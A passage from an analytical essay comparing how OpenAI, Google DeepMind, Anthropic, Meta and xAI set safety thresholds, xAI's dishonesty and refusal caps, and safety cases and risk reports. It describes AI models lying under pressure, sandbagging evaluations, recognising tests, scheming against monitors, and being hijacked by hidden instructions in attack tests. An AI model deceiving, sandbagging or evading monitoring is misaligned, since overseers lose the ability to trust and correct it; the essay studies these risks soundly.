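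LeCun was talking about a kind of AI that the five companies don't sell. In the same interview he agreed with critics that large language models are not controllable. He wanted systems that choose each output by optimising an objective with guardrails built into it. In a 2023 interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that such a system "by construction" could not produce an output that broke its guardrails. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports the same view from one of his talks. This is close to what advocates of guarantees want, which is a system that always meets its specification, though LeCun would use trial and error to find out whether the specification is right. He also expected language models to reach a dead end soon. They have kept improving, and the companies still build on them, so his argument gives little reassurance about the products the companies release.

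The engine comparison also supports the critics in one respect. After decades of engineering, regulators can certify jet engines against numerical failure rates without a general proof of safety. Much of the confidence in such numbers comes from experience. By a common statistical rule, if a machine runs for n hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n per hour. Showing that aircraft meet the American limit that Engels and colleagues cite, one in 100,000 per hour, would take 300,000 hours without a fatal accident. A hundred aircraft flying ten hours a day would log that in about ten months. Showing that a model meets Russell's limit for loss of control, one in a hundred million per year, would take 300 million years of operation. Running many copies at once wouldn't provide the needed evidence, because the copies share the same faults, and every new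 model would restart the count.

A twin-engine airliner can also survive an engine failure and land on the other engine, investigators can examine the broken parts, and an engine doesn't behave differently because an inspector is present. Still, TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's interview saying that aviation's trial and error had killed thousands of passengers over the years. LeCun said it would be stupid to put a thousand people on an untested jet and fly it across the Atlantic. His critics fear that the first real test of a sufficiently powerful AI would put everyone at risk.

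LeCun replies that there will be no such first flight. He expects AI to improve gradually from about the level of a cat. He also expects many groups to build systems, and well-behaved AI to police any that goes rogue. If he is right, failures will stay small enough to learn from.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits his account so far. After incidents with a model designed to work for long periods, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards. It turned the failures into new tests and found that improving results on those tests made the model behave more safely in use. That summer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". According to Heath's report, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, the company had paused training of its upcoming Astra model for two weeks and put a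 larger training run on hold.

People noticed these failures and had time to respond, as LeCun would predict. But Anthropic had warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. One would expect a series of manageable incidents early on in either case, so it can't settle whether a later failure would be manageable too.

The critics mostly accept that nobody can give a guarantee for general-purpose AI today, but they disagree about what developers should do in the meantime. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, objects that OpenAI treats uncertainty as a "Get Out Of Jail Free card". MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing extinction, developers should wait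 until they know how to build it safely. In an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed making AGI illegal unless it comes with at least a quantitative safety bound, and compared this with the rules for selling drugs.

OpenAI's best answer is that waiting would deprive developers of evidence they need. This is persuasive for systems whose failures people can reverse, but much less so for a system that might permanently escape control. OpenAI accepts that some future model's risks may be unacceptable even relative to its benefits, but doesn't say how high the risk would have to be. It says it would then probably test the model in secure settings, and might restrict it to trusted users.

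## Limits on capabilities and test scores in place of limits on risk

OpenAI has described the abilities that would make it add safeguards before releasing a model, but it hasn't named a probability of disaster that would make a model too dangerous to release. The other four companies have similarly published safety frameworks that rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model. A risk threshold would instead limit the probability of a given harm. When tests suggest that a model has reached a capability threshold, the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards or restrict the model.

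METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them, including one from each of the five companies, and describes their purpose as keeping risks "at an acceptable level". The companies have published a good deal about which capabilities worry them but very little about what level of risk they would accept.

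### Why the companies limit abilities

The industry explains its reasons most plainly in papers from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI but, according to its own list, not xAI. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) concedes that capability thresholds are "a less direct measure of risk than risk thresholds". The Forum still prefers them as a "compelling compromise" because they are easier to measure and, in its view, track danger better than compute thresholds, which depend only on the amount of computation used to train a model.

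Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), made much the same comparison in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), but gave risk thresholds a larger role. Their example of a risk threshold was a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They found such limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommended that companies first decide how much risk is too much, use that decision to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds from day to day. The companies have published the capability thresholds without the decision about risk, so outsiders can't tell whether a company set its thresholds where the risk becomes unacceptable or well past that point.

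A company would struggle to use a risk threshold directly, as an invented example shows. Suppose it decides that its model may add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. Suppose five groups a year seriously attempt one, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The model may then raise each group's chance by only two in 100,000, from 0.1% to 0.102%. The company would need about 40 million volunteers with the model and 40 million without it to detect a difference that small in an experiment at the usual statistical standards. Testing whether the model helps a biology student fix a failed lab protocol would cost far less.

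I think this is a good reason to steer by capability thresholds, but it's no reason to leave the risk threshold unstated.

The Forum compares AI frameworks with practice in nuclear energy and finance, which separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. Nuclear regulators do this partly with numbers, such as the American limit on how often core damage may occur. Engineers estimate that frequency from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators rather than by counting actual accidents.

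Capability thresholds also serve partly as a bound on risk while models are weak. A model that can't explain how to grow a virus adds almost nothing to the chance of a pandemic, however badly it behaves, and the remaining risk is mostly that testers missed an ability. Once a model crosses the threshold, this argument fails and the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough, but the threshold doesn't include a figure for how good they need to be.

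### What the thresholds contain

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "high" and a "critical" level of ability in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI defines the harm it wants to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These numbers describe how severe the harm would be, but to set a risk threshold, OpenAI would also have to state the highest probability of such harm that it would tolerate.

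OpenAI had to apply the critical level in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, then an upcoming model. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal test results and expert judgement. This standard is cautious because OpenAI doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous before acting. But outsiders can't tell whether "cannot rule out" meant a 5% or a 60% chance that Astra had these capabilities. Neither figure would be the chance that somebody would do severe harm with them.

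In May 2026, OpenAI also published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation", but notes that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. The difference could be large, since California's law, which xAI (2025) quotes in its own framework, covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

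Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) describes one for models that could alter people's beliefs and behaviour at scale in high-stakes contexts. The description gives no number for how many people would be affected, how large the change would be or how likely harm would be. In April 2026, version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* added a lower tier. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this tier triggers assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before it is critical. Google DeepMind (2025) writes that its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", but the published levels give outsiders no figure against which to check those determinations.

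Meta starts by describing a catastrophe, then works out how an attacker could cause it and how much its model would help. In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta set the threshold at a model that would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios. A company could almost always argue that a model fell short of this, since an attacker might manage with a rival's model or a textbook. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a second version, which lowers the threshold to a model that would "substantially contribute". This partly addresses the complaint from the AI Safety Index's reviewers that Meta had set its trigger too high, but the new threshold still contains no number, and assessors could reasonably disagree about what counts as substantial.

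Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, current when METR made its comparison, set one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Specifying a degree makes this more concrete than "substantially contribute", because testers can recruit people who have one. But the policy doesn't quantify "significantly help" either. Anthropic had already moved to version 3 when the Future of Life Institute advised it to adopt quantitative thresholds.

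In its summary of the July 2026 scorecard, the Institute wrote that the companies' frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", but it used the stronger phrase "rarely quantitative" in its detailed findings. The stronger phrase better fits the thresholds described here, none of which includes a test score or a probability.

### xAI's two caps

xAI took a different route and published numbers that anyone could compare with its test results. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, the company left a blank to fill in later. It proposed a cap of "X% (e.g. 15%)" on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories and on which expert virologists average 22.1%.

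The finished framework came out on 20 August 2025 without a cap on that test. xAI (2025) instead set two "risk acceptance criteria" for releasing a system. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test that xAI had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test. The company promised further caps tied to other tests. It also said it was particularly concerned with requests that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This is close to a risk threshold, but it has "non-trivial" in place of a numerical probability.

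MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The tester puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful and records its answer, then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, helped design the test.

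The scores below come from the model cards that xAI published with its releases while the cap was in force.

| Model | Date | Dishonesty on MASK (cap: below 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% |
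| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% (modified test) |

xAI published the 50% cap on the same day that it updated its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which contains Grok 4's score of 43%. The company doesn't explain why it chose 50%. The limit is just above its best model's score, so it looks more like a description of that model than a judgement about how much lying is safe.

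Six days later xAI exceeded the cap. Its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported 71.9% for a model that writes software. xAI argued that the result didn't pose serious concerns because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. A test of lying in conversation may indeed reveal little about how a model writes code. But xAI hadn't made an exception for coding models when it set the cap, and it acknowledged in the same card that customers could use this one as a general chat model. A coding agent also acts on real computers, so it is odd to exempt one from a rule about loss of control. The watchdog AI Lab Watch pointed out the breach in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, and Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported it as a violation of xAI's policy.

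The next release exceeded the cap in one of its two modes. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the model was dishonest 63% of the time when it answered without reasoning first, and 54% of the time even with an added instruction to be truthful. xAI advised developers who needed a truthful model to leave reasoning on.

Grok 4.1 narrowly passed in both modes. MASK has 1,000 questions. If xAI used all of them, a measured rate of 49% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the underlying rate could have been on either side of the cap.

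The cap on restricted questions is harder to check, because xAI reported no score on that test in the cards for Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 or Grok 4 Fast. The nearest figures, in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), are for the filter that screens users' questions. The filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions, which would satisfy a cap of 5%, but it missed 20% when testers added text designed to fool it. For chemistry, the rate rose from zero to 12%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* had already criticized xAI for not specifying whether its cap applied with or without such attacks. xAI may still have met the cap under attack, because the model itself can refuse a question that gets past the filter, but the company didn't publish a combined rate.

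### Why a passing score doesn't bound the risk

If a model answers exactly one restricted question in 20, someone who can reword a question and try again has a better than one-in-20 chance of getting an answer. If each attempt succeeds independently, 14 attempts give about an even chance and 45 give about 90%. At the 20% rate that xAI measured for its filter under attack, ten attempts would give an 89% chance.

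The number of answers they need matters just as much. Someone who needs ten separate pieces of help, and gets one try at each, has about one chance in ten trillion of getting them all. With 100 tries at each, the chance is 94%, even though the model's test score is the same. These figures are only illustrative, because they assume that attempts are independent and real attempts are not. For example, a filter that recognises a topic may block every rewording of a question, and a trick that works once may work on every question. An average score over a fixed set of questions doesn't show which of these is true of a model.

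Knowing how likely a model is to give harmful answers is not enough to calculate the risk of catastrophe. A rough formula for the number of extra attacks per year is N × q × s, where N is the number of people who try to misuse the model each year, q is the chance that each gets the help they need, and s is the chance that this help makes an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed. If q is one half, ten people try and s is one in a million, the model adds one attack every 200,000 years. With the same q, a thousand people trying and an s of one in a thousand, it adds one every two years. xAI's cap constrains only q, and not very tightly.

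AI Lab Watch concluded that meeting xAI's caps "provides little evidence of safety". That seems a little harsh on the question cap. A filter that stops 19 requests out of 20 makes an attacker work harder, and the repeated attempts give xAI a chance to notice and close the account. The criticism is fair for the MASK cap, because nobody has even a rough formula for converting a dishonesty rate into a probability of losing control. xAI reasoned that deception "may heighten" the overall risk. This is plausible, since a model that lies is harder to supervise, but a weak model that lies half the time could do less damage than a very capable one that lies on one question in 100, if that question is about its own plans.

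The MASK score also depends on how the model is set up. Adding an instruction to be truthful cut Grok 4 Fast's dishonesty rate with reasoning from 47% to 21%, but xAI didn't include that instruction in the version it deployed. MASK also counts a model as lying only if its beliefs are consistent, so a confused model that gives a different answer each time would be scored as honest.

Test questions can also be unrepresentative because of simple mistakes. When xAI evaluated Grok 4.1, it found that an error had limited the refusal tests in its earlier model cards to English prompts. It had reported that Grok 4 answered 0% of plainly harmful requests. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7%. Part of that gap may be a real difference between the models, but readers of the earlier card could not have known that five of the languages were missing.

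xAI warned in the framework that a model might also behave better when it recognises a test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported that the model mentioned being in a test in 9% of the company's alignment audits, and that it might have noticed in others without mentioning it.

The same card shows that a model can do well on one safety measure and badly on others. Grok 4.20 had the lowest dishonesty rate in the table, but in another test attackers hijacked it in 33% of attempts by hiding instructions in material it was working with, compared with 2% for Grok 4. It also carried out 30% of the harmful tasks in a test of AI agents, up from 14%. Both results bear directly on whether people can keep control of a system that acts for them, but xAI had no cap on either. The company judged that Grok 4.20 didn't pose significantly more risk than earlier models.

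### The caps disappear

xAI kept both caps when it revised its framework in December 2025 to comply with California's new law. They are absent from the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, nearly four weeks after the AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence. In that version, xAI (2026) calls it "difficult to directly predict the occurrence probabilities" of particular ways of losing control. It writes that it will release a model only if the risks are "acceptable", and that it will consult "risk tiers" to decide. It doesn't list the tiers or mention the old caps.

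xAI has nevertheless continued to report that its models pass. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published in July, the company described the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold". A month later, in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), it placed the new model below the "safety thresholds" in the June framework, which contains no such figures. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology test and Grok 4.6 scored 67.4%. If the test has a threshold, it must be higher than that, or more than three times the experts' average. The February 2025 draft had suggested 15%. The two aren't directly comparable, because the draft's cap was part of a plan for safeguards and xAI ran the later tests with safeguards off. But a reader of the 2026 cards can't tell what score would have counted as a failure.

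The dishonesty scores have also changed meaning, because xAI now uses a regraded version of MASK that doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change is defensible, since playing a role isn't lying. Grok 4.5 scored 0.67% on this version and Grok 4.6 scored 1.90%. These scores can't be compared with the 71.9% of a year earlier, because nobody outside xAI knows how much of the fall comes from the new grading. The rate also nearly tripled between the two models, and without a cap there is no agreed point at which such a rise would matter.

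xAI gives no reason for dropping the numbers. One possible reason is that they had become a liability. Drew noted in 2025 that the Californian law would require the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies, so a company that publishes a precise cap gives regulators a precise way to show that it broke one. The law can't be the whole explanation, because xAI kept both caps in the version it wrote to comply with it. But the incentive applies to every developer. People could show that xAI had broken its rule only because the rule had a number in it. Nobody could show as easily that a Meta model had "substantially contributed" to a threat.

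The new framework is closer in one respect to what the critics want. xAI now commits to estimating "the probability and severity of harm" for each major risk, a commitment it never made while it had the caps. It says it will document the results but doesn't promise to publish them.

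## Safety cases and risk reports in place of numbers

While xAI promises estimates that it may keep private, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta publish long arguments that a model is safe enough, and state the conclusion in words such as "low" or "acceptable". Google DeepMind calls such an argument a safety case. Anthropic publishes its arguments in risk reports, and Meta in safety and preparedness reports.

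### How a safety case is built

Engineers used safety cases long before anyone applied them to AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A case therefore covers only that application and environment. An argument that a chatbot can safely answer questions from the public doesn't cover the same model with access to a company's servers.

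To build a safety case, an engineer starts with a claim about the system and breaks it into smaller claims that would together make it true. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as test results, or an assumption the engineer is prepared to defend. A good case also lists its defeaters, which are reasons why a step might be wrong. The engineer should either answer each defeater or admit it as a remaining doubt.

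Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining it and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The safety case's top claim was that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Google DeepMind argued that an AI would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running, to cause such harm. It used the model's results on test tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

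The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the reviewers looked for ways they could be false. They found that people had caused enormous damage without stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These were accidents, so they don't prove that a scheming AI could cause such damage without stealth. But they show that a single change to an important system can cause it if ordinary checks miss the change. Google DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and the reviewers found little more than an analogy to support this.

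The reviewers also found gaps in the claim itself. Google DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so they had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to release the model or had written it purely as research. Even so, they thought the case was unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model.

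A safety case can include numbers without changing its form. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses how to combine confidence in the parts of an inability argument into confidence in the top claim. The simplest method is to add up the probabilities that each part is wrong. If an engineer is 90% sure that scheming requires both abilities and 95% sure that the model lacks one of them, the chance that at least one premise is wrong is at most 15%. This is the chance that the argument fails, which differs from the chance of a catastrophe because a model that could cause harm might never try. To get a probability of harm, the engineer would also have to estimate how likely harm is if the argument fails.

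### Google DeepMind's argument from inability

Shah and colleagues present their paper as Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AGI, so it carries more weight as a company position than a researcher's personal essay would. They also call it a roadmap with many open problems. They considered the inability argument appropriate for the models of 2025. The argument is attractive because a developer who can show that a model is too weak to do serious damage doesn't have to show that it is well behaved.

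For misuse, the developer works out how an attacker could cause severe harm and what help the attacker would need from a model. Testers can't ethically ask an amateur to build a biological weapon with the model's advice, so they use proxy tasks, such as exam questions about making a pathogen. If the model does badly on these, the developer has some evidence that it couldn't help much with the real task.

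A low score on a test for dangerous abilities means little unless the testers drew out the model's full ability. An attacker may find a better prompt, connect the model to software tools or train it further. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which tools and step-by-step reasoning raised scores on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times. Testers should therefore try such improvements themselves, though nobody knows how much effort is enough. Companies also need a safety margin because they don't test constantly. If a company sets its alert threshold well below the dangerous level, a model that stays under the threshold is unlikely to become dangerous before the next round of tests.

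Much of this carries over to misalignment, where the danger comes from the model's own aims. A model that is too poor at hacking to help a skilled criminal probably can't do much harm by hacking on its own either. Shah and colleagues add an argument that applies only to misaligned models. To carry out a long deception, a model has to understand its situation, work out that hiding its aims or gaining power would help it achieve them, and act subtly enough to go unnoticed. If tests show that it lacks one of these abilities, the developer can rule out this kind of deception without imagining every form it could take. But models will acquire these general abilities before they can cause any particular catastrophe, so the argument stops working early.

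A misaligned model may also undermine the tests by deliberately doing badly on them. Researchers call this sandbagging, and some models have already done it in simple experiments that gave them a reason to. One remedy is to train the model on examples of experts doing the task well, which makes it harder for the model to hide an ability. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a capable model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. Training on expert demonstrations often brought the hidden ability back without the password. The result is encouraging, but that model had only learned to imitate a weaker one, and a model that actively resisted the training might be harder to expose.

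Shah and colleagues warned in April 2025 that the inability argument against misalignment might "stop applying soon". The argument has already begun to fail for misuse. OpenAI couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra in August 2026, and Meta had reached a similar conclusion about one of its models in July. Once a model has a dangerous ability, Google DeepMind would argue instead that monitoring would detect harmful behaviour in time for people to stop it.

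The paper sets its standards for safety cases in words rather than numbers. A safety case for misuse should show that the risk is "tolerably low", and one for misalignment should show that the developer has reduced it to "an appropriate level". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Google DeepMind with specifying the contents of its safety cases in more detail than other companies do, including the likelihood and consequences of misuse and the record of past incidents. But the assessment found no quantified confidence level or safety margin in the company's safety framework for deciding when a risk is acceptable.

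Shah and colleagues acknowledge one reason for this. Testers who attack a model's safeguards can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous ability, but "more research is needed to relate that to overall risk". For example, a developer who knows that testers needed 40 hours to get past a filter still doesn't know how many attackers would put in the same effort.

They also don't start from proofs. Approaches with theoretical guarantees could be more robust, but it's unclear whether these will be ready in time, and they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore favour measures that developers can add to today's systems at short notice. They doubt that anyone could develop a mathematical theory covering everything a widely used AI might encounter. But they point out that nobody can safely wait to observe a severe harm before acting, citing the atomic bomb physicists'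 worry about igniting the atmosphere.

### From Anthropic's sketches to its risk reports

Anthropic's early work on safety cases was tentative. Roger Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) outlined arguments that a developer might use for models at ASL-4, a tier in the company's safety policy for models with sophisticated strategic abilities. One sketch relied on interpretability. Another relied on AI control, which means restricting and monitoring a model so that it couldn't do much harm even if it tried. The third examined whether training had given the model any incentive to become dangerous. Grosse published the sketches on a company blog but stressed that they weren't an official plan and that none of them "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

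A complete attempt followed in October 2025. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to write an "affirmative case" for future models above a certain capability threshold, explaining how it had reduced misalignment risk to acceptable levels. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a practice case for Claude Opus 4 before the policy required one. They concluded that the risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not completely negligible".

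They based this conclusion on two general grounds: they were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. They didn't think these grounds were sufficient, so they also examined individual routes to disaster. Bowman (2025) described this work in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The work took six months and information from hundreds of people, and the resulting 60-page report covered nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. Bowman found that existing models could do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. Working with real deployments also revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

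The title of Bowman's talk calls the document a safety case, but Bowman and colleagues avoid the term in the report itself. They explain that it might imply they had shown the risk to be at some level fixed in advance, when they were only describing the risk as they found it. This matters to anyone who wants a bound, because the pilot report had no predetermined limit on risk.

Anthropic's internal reviewers and METR both endorsed the pilot's assessment of the risk, though they questioned some of the evidence and reasoning. They also saw passages that Anthropic removed from the published version because the text might help people misuse AI or would reveal too much commercially sensitive information (Anthropic, 2025).

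Risk reports began as practice and became routine in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February covered the company's models together, and separate reports covered important new models. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had a chapter of rules for these reports, including what they must contain, what Anthropic may redact and how outsiders review them. The reports' conclusions changed as the models improved. The table gives the conclusions on misalignment from the pilot, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview and the company-wide report of August.

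| Date | Models | Anthropic's verdict on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Company-wide, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Low |

The reports define the danger somewhat differently, so the rows aren't on a single scale. The direction is still clear, and Anthropic itself reported that the risk had risen. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The two ratings don't show whether the risk grew by a tenth or tenfold.

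### The August 2026 report, claim by claim

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section is the most useful example here because it concerns loss of control and because Anthropic divides the argument into eight numbered claims. METR reviewed this section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

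Anthropic begins with an argument close to Google DeepMind's, that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". This is weaker than saying that they can't cause harm, so the argument needs further support. Anthropic then considers three ways a model might be misaligned: the problem could be one the company already knows about, an undiscovered one that appears only in certain contexts, or an undiscovered one that affects the model's behaviour generally.

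Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed would be the most alarming possibility, and Anthropic calls it "very unlikely". It offers four reasons:

- Experience with its earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular processes used to train these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
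- The company's alignment assessment, in which it examines the models for signs of misalignment, makes it unlikely.

None of these four reasons supports "very unlikely" on its own, but together they can support a stronger conclusion if no single error would undermine them all.

The argument most clearly needs a probability for the alignment assessment, whose value depends on how often it would catch a misaligned model. Suppose, for illustration, that the other evidence leaves a 5% chance of hidden misalignment and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. A clean result would lower that chance to about 1% if the assessment catches four in five misaligned models, but only to about 4% if it catches one in five because the models recognise they are being tested. Anthropic can estimate the catch rate by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its methods expose them.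 It would then have to show that naturally misaligned models are no harder to catch than the ones it trained.

Anthropic next considers safeguards such as monitoring, isolated computing environments and reviews of code changes. It thinks these are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it from unknown pervasive misalignment. So for the most alarming possibility, Anthropic relies more on the misalignment being absent than on its safeguards working. If "somewhat likely" meant 60%, the safeguards would fail 40% of the time, and the combined chance of hidden misalignment and failed safeguards in the invented example would be about 0.4% with the better assessment and 1.6% with the worse one.

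This multiplication is valid only if the safeguard failure rate is the rate for models that have already fooled the assessment. Such models would probably also be better than average at evading monitors. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognises tests could hide both its abilities and its aims, which would weaken both the opening claim about covert capabilities and the alignment assessment. The other limitations Anthropic lists are that covert abilities may be stronger than it thinks, that abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

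Some of the claims would be harder to include in a calculation. Anthropic says that the "expected harm" from both known misalignment and unknown, context-dependent misalignment is low. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so a low value could mean frequent small accidents or a remote chance of an enormous one. Anyone estimating the probability of catastrophe would have to distinguish between these possibilities. Anthropic also claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that it has considered the dangers that matter. A probability for that claim would have to account for dangers that nobody at Anthropic has thought of.

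The report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude's approval of an argument about its own trustworthiness would be weak evidence of safety, since a misaligned Claude would also have reason to approve it. The review could still help by finding mistakes.

### What Meta, OpenAI and xAI publish

Meta promised in April 2026 to publish safety and preparedness reports containing its risk assessments, its reasons for releasing a model and the limitations it was still working on. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets out the categories for these reports and covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged that using the model within its Meta AI assistant presented "acceptable levels of residual risks", meaning the risks that remain once safeguards are in place.

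Meta assesses risk by testing its models with and without safeguards. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta couldn't rule out that the model without safeguards met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons and for cybersecurity. After adding and testing several layers of protection, it concluded that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower" and released the model for that reason. For loss of control, Meta's safety argument still depends on the model's limited capabilities, which it judged to be below the high-risk threshold.

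The justification depends on how much the safeguards reduce the risk. A company could support this part with the share of attacks that get through and the number of attacks it expects. The verdict itself is much less informative, because "moderate or lower" covers everything from a negligible risk to one just below "high". In its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta again couldn't rule out high risk in chemistry and biology, and relied on the protections it had validated for Muse Spark. This is reasonable if the two models respond to attacks in the same way, but protections that worked on Muse Spark might fail on a model that reasons differently.

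OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out a similar two-part assessment. Staff write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections against misuse. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove the leaders' power to overrule the group. The Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing the breadth of its tests and its work with outside testers. The Institute was praising evidence that would go into a safety case, and its ranking doesn't show that OpenAI has published a complete one.

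OpenAI has also contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses the danger from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic, Google and Meta took part too. METR doesn't list xAI among the participants.

xAI's nearest equivalents to these reports are its model cards. They contain test scores and sometimes a brief judgement, such as the statement that Grok 4.20 posed no significantly greater risk than earlier models. A safety case would also explain why those scores make the model safe enough to release. If xAI published the risk estimates it has promised to make, along with the reasoning, it would come closer to what the critics want than Anthropic's verdict of "low" does.

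### The case for showing the argument

In these documents, the companies give compatible reasons for preferring arguments to numbers. Shah and colleagues can't yet convert the results of attacks on a model into an overall risk. Bowman and colleagues didn't want to imply that they had met a target when they had only assessed the situation. Either group could have published a percentage, but it would have looked more precise than the knowledge behind it. A written argument lets readers see which parts are well supported and which are guesses.

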